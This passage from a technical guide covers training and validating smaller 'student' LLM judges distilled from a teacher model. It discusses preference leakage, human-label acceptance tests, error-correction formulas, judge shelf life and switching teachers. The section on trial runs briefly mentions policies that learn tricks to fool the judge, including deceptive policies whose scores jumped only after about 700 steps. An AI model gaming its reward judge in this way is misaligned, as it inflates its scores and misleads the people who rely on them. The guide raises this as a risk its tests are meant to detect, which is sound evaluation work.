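| Student, SFT on the teacher's answers | 79.8% | 62.9% | 31.8% |
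| Student, full method | 83.0% | 64.2% | 40.0% |

All three tests are scored against answer keys, independently of the teacher. Even so, the student's two-point lead on GSM8K is weak evidence that it surpassed the teacher. It was trained on that benchmark's training problems, and it remained four points behind on the altered versions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.7% on GSM8K in tests by Geng and colleagues, so a different prompt or version of the teacher might have removed the lead. On MMLU-Pro, the student led by only 0.14 points. The same student reached 82.6% on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that scored 93.2%.

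With the smaller teacher, the reward model could tell the 3-billion-parameter student's correct GSM8K answers from its incorrect ones only about 68% of the time. The feedback still helped, as the full method beat SFT on every test.

### When the student catches up

Some methods skip judging by assuming that the teacher's answer is always better. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat with answers that small students had written before any training. They gave each student a short round of SFT on the teacher's answers, then used DPO to train it to prefer those answers to its own.

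Students scored higher than their teacher on some tests, but this doesn't show that they write better, because the judge was related to the teacher. On one set of questions, a Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 51.9 and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9. A score of 50 meant parity with GPT-4o, which was also the judge and comes from the same company as GPT-5-Chat. The student had learned directly from GPT-5-Chat's writing, the kind of training that produced the most preference leakage in earlier experiments.

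Chen and colleagues warn that their assumption that the teacher's answer is better gets weaker as students approach the teacher's ability. They consider it safe for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters but not for ones with 72 billion or more. The rule mislabels every pair in which the student's answer is actually better. According to the label-noise formula, mislabelling 5% of pairs does little harm, but at 45% the builder would need about 100 times as many labels as with no errors, and above 50% most labels would be wrong.

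The problem may appear even within a single training run. A Qwen student's final score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 when the researchers replaced the rejected answers after 100 steps with new ones from the partly trained student, and to 47.8 when they did so after 200 steps. They think this happened because the new answers were no longer reliably worse than the teacher's.

The alternative is to judge both answers and prefer the student's when it scores higher. In 2024 experiments reported in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way over three rounds of DPO. In each round, GPT-4o scored five of the student's answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. The last column counts only the training pairs that compare a student answer with GPT-4o's.

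| Round | GPT-4o's average score | Student's average score | Pairs in which the student's answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 3.28 | 9% |
| 2 | 4.42 | 4.43 | 47% |
| 3 | 4.26 | 4.52 | 56% |

The last column shows the share of labels that would have been wrong, according to GPT-4o's own scores, if the researchers had always marked GPT-4o's answer as better. In a separate run that used this rule, the student's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o was 35.2%, compared with 43.9% when the labels were based on the scores. Without the length correction, the two runs had almost equal win rates, so the size of the benefit from using the scores depends on a correction that may be unreliable for answers this long.

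The table also overstates the student's progress. A student answer counted as a win if it scored one point higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's answer had to score two points higher to win. GPT-4o's average score fell even though its answers were fixed before training, perhaps because the later prompts were harder or because it was scoring them beside better student answers. In a direct comparison on 805 new prompts, the student won 388 times, lost 416 and tied once, too small a gap to show that either was better. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and may have favoured a student trained on its own answers.

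Tsai and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. This should have been a cleaner test, because GPT-4o then judged only the final results. The 8-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o in 47.5% of comparisons, compared with 39.9% for its 70-billion-parameter teacher. After correction for length, the student was slightly behind its teacher, at 40.1% against 41.4%. The researchers did not record which model wrote the extra answer in each group, so the student may still have learned from GPT-4o's writing.

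## Testing the student and keeping it valid

The easiest test of a student judge is how often it agrees with the teacher on verdicts left out of training. But this test counts the teacher's mistakes as correct, and the answers being judged usually come from the same models as those in the training data. An acceptance test needs evidence that doesn't come from the teacher. The builder should decide what would stop deployment before seeing any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing result afterwards.

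### Human labels the teacher never saw

The test starts with human-labelled pairs that were not used in building the student. If the builder used some pairs to choose the teacher's instructions, filter its labels or decide when to stop training, the student's score on them will be too high. Public test sets are also risky, because the teacher's training data may include them. New prompts from the student's intended use avoid both problems.

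If the student agrees with people on a share *p* of *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 labelled pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. If the teacher scores 80% and the student 82%, the sample is too small to show that the student is better. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

| Human-labelled pairs | Margin at 80% agreement |
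|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points |
| 1,600 | 2.0 points |
| 6,400 | 1.0 point |

Testing the teacher and student on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 400 pairs. If the student leads by 2 percentage points, it is right on 24 of the 40 and the teacher on 16. Forty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

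### Results for each kind of prompt

A judge can have good overall accuracy and still be weak in one subject or biased towards length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases separately and gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a susceptibility score of 66.0% for length, 13.5% for the bias that affected it least, and 35.2% overall. Uneven accuracy also distorts anything the builder later measures with the judge, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns.

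The builder should therefore split the results by kind of prompt and by each suspected bias, such as whether the better answer is the longer one. Small groups can reveal only large failures. If 400 pairs fall into eight groups of 50, each group's margin of error at 80% agreement is 11 points, and the chance that at least one group falls outside its margin by luck is about one in three. Choosing a few important groups in advance helps, as does labelling more pairs from any group that looks bad before acting on the result.

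### Pairs on which teacher and student disagree

Human labels are most useful for comparing the student with the teacher when they cover the pairs on which the two disagree. If both judge 2,000 new pairs and disagree on 200, people need to label only those 200 to find out which judge is more accurate. If people agree with the student on 120 and the teacher on 80, the student leads by 40 pairs out of 2,000, or 2 percentage points. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

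These labels don't reveal mistakes that the student inherited, because both judges make them. People should therefore also label a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. If they accept the shared verdict in 85 of 100 such pairs, the estimates are:

- Student: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%
- Teacher: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%

The 300 labels measure the 2-point difference well, but they measure each judge's accuracy only to within about six points. Reading the disagreements can also reveal faults that may not show up in the totals, such as a student's habit of choosing the more confident answer.

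### An evaluator unrelated to the teacher

Because of preference leakage, a model from another family should join the teacher in comparing a student policy's answers from before and after training. If the trained version's win rate is 65% according to the teacher but 52% according to the other model, much of the gain may reflect the teacher's particular preferences. Human labels on the comparisons where the two evaluators disagree can settle the question.

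Adding many more evaluators helps little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared the spread of the models' labels with the spread of human opinion. The panel matched the human spread about as closely as two to four human labels per item would have. The researchers extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would barely improve on this, because the models share so many errors.

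The researchers also found that a panel of the most accurate models was never the best choice. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the top six models with much lower-ranked ones made the panel's errors more varied and its majority verdict slightly more accurate. A builder choosing a second evaluator should likewise look for one that makes different mistakes from the teacher, even if it scores a little lower.

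### A trial run that people read

Before using the student judge as the reward for training, the builder should briefly train a policy against it and have people read the policy's answers. They should read a random sample and, separately, the highest-scoring answers, where tricks that fool the judge are most likely to appear. If a fault appears in none of 100 random answers, the builder can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3% of answers.

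A trial that shows no problems is evidence only about runs of similar length. A 300-step trial would have missed the deceptive policies trained against copies of gpt-oss-120b, because their scores jumped only after 700 steps or more. A longer run therefore needs further measurements along the way.

### Results that should stop deployment

| Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Human labels | The student could plausibly be worse than the teacher by more than the loss the builder agreed to accept |
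| Results by group | The student does no better than its untrained base model on an important group, and a second batch of labels confirms it |
| Disagreements | One irrelevant feature, such as length, explains most of the student's errors |
| Unrelated evaluator | The gain disappears, and people don't see it either |
| Trial run | Readers find a repeated trick, or the reward rises while people like the answers no better |

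The rule for human labels needs a sample large enough for a good student to pass. Suppose the builder will accept a loss of 2 points of accuracy, and the student is exactly as accurate as the teacher but disagrees with it on 10% of pairs. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is 3.1 points, so the student will usually fail. With 1,000 pairs it has about an even chance of passing, and with 2,000 about an 80% chance.

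When a judge checks answers for a fault, the limit on its raw results must allow for its errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the conversion:

limit on flagged answers = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × acceptable fault rate

If the judge flags 90% of faulty answers and 5% of good ones, and the builder will accept faults in 2% of answers, the limit on the share of answers flagged is 5% + 85% × 2% = 6.7%. Most of the flagged answers at that limit would be false alarms. The judge's two flag rates come from a small human-labelled sample, so the builder should set the limit somewhat lower to allow for uncertainty.

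### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few human labels

A student judge that does well on these tests can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its raw pass rate will still differ from the rate people would give. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It passes 60% of all answers when half are correct and 84% when 90% are correct, so a 40-point improvement looks like 24 points.

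The researchers estimate the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample and reverse their effect:

true rate = (raw pass rate + share of incorrect answers failed − 1) / (share of correct answers passed + share of incorrect answers failed − 1)

For a raw pass rate of 60%, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, which matches the true pass rate.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the human average instead. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People also grade a random sample of 200, of which the judge passes 75% and people pass 68%. The sample seems to contain a higher share of good-looking answers than the full set, so the method lowers the human figure by 5 points, to 63%. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to people's, the builder should apply only part of the adjustment.

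The table compares the methods for the judge in the first example, assuming half the answers are correct, with 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Reversing the judge's error rates | 8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the best weight | 5.5 points |

Reversing the judge's error rates is less precise here than using human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time for the method to do better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, and none met their condition for beating human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval.

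The error-rate method has an advantage when the human labels are older than the answers. Suppose half the answers in the labelled batch were correct, and the judge's pass rate was 10 points too high. In a new batch, 75% are correct and the judge also passes 75%. Subtracting the old 10-point gap gives 65%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 75%. But the formula also fails if the judge's error rates have changed, so both methods still need new labels.

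### How many human labels a judge can save

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and people's. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference cuts the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 1 / (1 − ρ²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that no other unbiased method does better when verdicts are binary and people label a random sample. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

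Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right on 900 of the answers. The judge's value depends on which 100 answers it misjudges.

| The judge's errors | What each human label is worth |
|---|---|
| It passes every answer, including the 100 wrong ones | 1.0 labels |
| It fails 50 correct answers and passes 50 wrong ones | 1.25 labels |
| It catches every wrong answer but also fails 100 correct ones | 1.8 labels |

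The judge agrees with the truth on 90% of answers in every row. Even in the best case, half the answers it fails are correct, so a failing verdict is weak evidence of a mistake.

In experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, the factor exceeded two only when a strong judge evaluated a much weaker model, and it was often well below two. The limit rises as the judge improves, so the factor can reach four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Judging may also be much easier than answering, which is one reason to train a specialised student judge.

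Dorner and colleagues also show how a judge with high agreement can rank models wrongly. Suppose the judge marks multiple-choice answers against its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each model loses a mark for every one of those extra correct answers, so the best model can come last. In general, a judge with 90% agreement can be relied on to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

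Later work has looked for better ways to spend the human labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend a simple method to start with:

1. Sort all the answers into ten groups by the judge's score.
2. Have people label a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size.
3. Average the human labels within each group, then weight each average by the group's size.

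After this step, the best further correction the researchers tested reduced the squared error by only 1–5%. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, suggests collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. That can reduce the number of ratings needed, but Liu, Zou and colleagues found that uneven sampling sometimes backfires, because a judge can be confident about answers that people disagree about.

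To compare two models, the builder needs human labels for both, because the judge may make different errors on each model's answers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the comparison more precise. In machine translation tests, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026) found that using different prompts increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. When they relied on one judge's scores alone, their 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

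### How long a student judge stays accurate

The models that a judge grades keep improving. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured what this does to a judge that stays the same. It defines three properties:

- **Future-proofing** is how well a judge trained on weaker models' answers grades stronger models' answers.
- **Backward compatibility** is how well a judge trained on stronger models' answers grades weaker models' answers, compared with a judge trained on those.
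- **Question generalisation** is how well a judge grades answers to new questions, compared with new answers to questions from its training.

The main experiment used competition-style mathematics problems with known solutions. The weaker models solved 17–26% of them, and the stronger models, most of which were newer, solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising the better model's style.

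GPT-4o wrote the judgements used for training, and the researchers checked its verdicts against the known solutions. They then trained three student judges on about 70,000 pairs from the weaker models and, separately, on about 70,000 from the stronger ones. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer in both orders on new questions, after training with SFT and DPO together.

| Student judge | Trained on weaker, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on weaker |
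|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on stronger models' answers, across training methods. The paper treats this as a failure to generalise, but the stronger models' answers were also harder to judge. Before any training, the three models used as judges already scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on them, about as large a drop on average.

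Comparing two judges on the same test gives better evidence that judges go out of date. When tested on stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers beat judges trained on weaker models' answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gains were smallest with SFT alone. Retraining did little harm on older answers, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

Scores often dropped more on new questions. Mistral-24B, trained on the stronger models' answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to familiar questions and 71.1% on new questions. A builder who reuses training prompts in the acceptance test could therefore overestimate the student's score on new questions by about ten points. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, scores changed in the same direction but generally by less.

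The researchers also tried updating the old judges with one further round of DPO on the stronger models' answers. The updated judges scored 3.7 to 4.3 points lower on those answers than judges trained from scratch on the same answers, although the paper's text describes the advantage of retraining as largely gone. The update was much shorter than the full training, so a longer one might do better. The researchers did not test training from scratch on the old and new answers together, a natural choice for a builder who has kept both.

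### What to store while the teacher is available

| What to save | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| The prompt, the answers, which model wrote each one and the order shown | A new teacher can judge the same material |
| The full instructions, model version, date and settings | The builder can trace a change in the scores to its cause |
| The raw output, before any software extracts the score | The builder can repair extraction errors |
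| Written reasons, and probabilities if available | A future student can learn from more than the verdict |
| Several verdicts on each of a sample of pairs | The builder can distinguish firm preferences from near-ties |
| Human labels and the instructions given to the raters | A new teacher has a standard that the old one did not set |

A single saved verdict can hide the teacher's uncertainty. In a test described in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), for 43% of pairs, the judge's chance of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80%, so asking again could easily have produced the opposite verdict.

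Human labels are hard to replace too. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions graded by experts, notes that another group of evaluators would give different numbers and that the original experts become unavailable over time.

The builder should also reserve about 500 answers, scored by both the teacher and people, as an anchor set that is never used for training. The answers should range from poor to the best that any current model can write, because future students will probably produce more answers at the top of that range.

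### When to relabel

The shelf-life results suggest collecting new labels whenever the judge starts grading a clearly stronger model or a new kind of question. A judge used in training also needs new labels as the policy's answers change. In between, a small, regular sample of human labels can catch gradual decline in the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reliable rankings need continued human sampling even when the judge is highly accurate.

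Suppose the student agreed with people on 80% of 400 pairs at acceptance, and people now label 100 new pairs a month. If true agreement falls to 70%, the margin of error on the measured change is about 10 points, so one month's sample has only an even chance of showing the decline. Pooling three months of labels reduces the margin to about 6.5 points. The builder can also track the student's average score, its confidence and how often it prefers the longer answer, none of which requires human labels. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to collect more labels early.

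### Changing teachers without a break in the scores

A new teacher may be stricter than the old one, so the same answer can get a 7 one month and a 6 the next. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that such scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge changes. To correct for this, the builder has the new teacher score the anchor set and converts its scores to the old scale, much as exam boards do when they replace one version of a test with another.

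Suppose the old teacher's scores on the anchor set averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the new teacher's average 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The conversion is

score on the old scale = 6.8 + (1.5 / 1.2) × (new score − 5.9)

A 7.1 from the new teacher becomes 8.3. The old teacher need not still be available, because the builder has its scores on file.

The conversion changes the scale but not the ranking. If the new teacher ranks the anchor answers in a noticeably different order, it is measuring something different, and comparing both rankings with the human labels can show whether that is an improvement. The builder should also check the conversion on each kind of prompt, since a teacher that is stricter only about code needs a separate conversion for code. If the teachers disagree about quality, starting a new series of scores and publishing both series for a while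 is more honest.

The next student should train only on the new teacher's labels, because adding the old teacher's would mix two scales. The new teacher can relabel the stored answers and also label answers from current models. The new student is then put through the full acceptance test. Running the old and new students on the same live answers for a few weeks shows where their verdicts differ before anyone relies on the new one.

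Pass rates corrected with human labels are easier to compare when the judge changes, because they estimate what people would say regardless of which judge gave the automated verdicts. They still depend on the raters, so whenever the raters change, the new raters should also label some of the old anchor answers.
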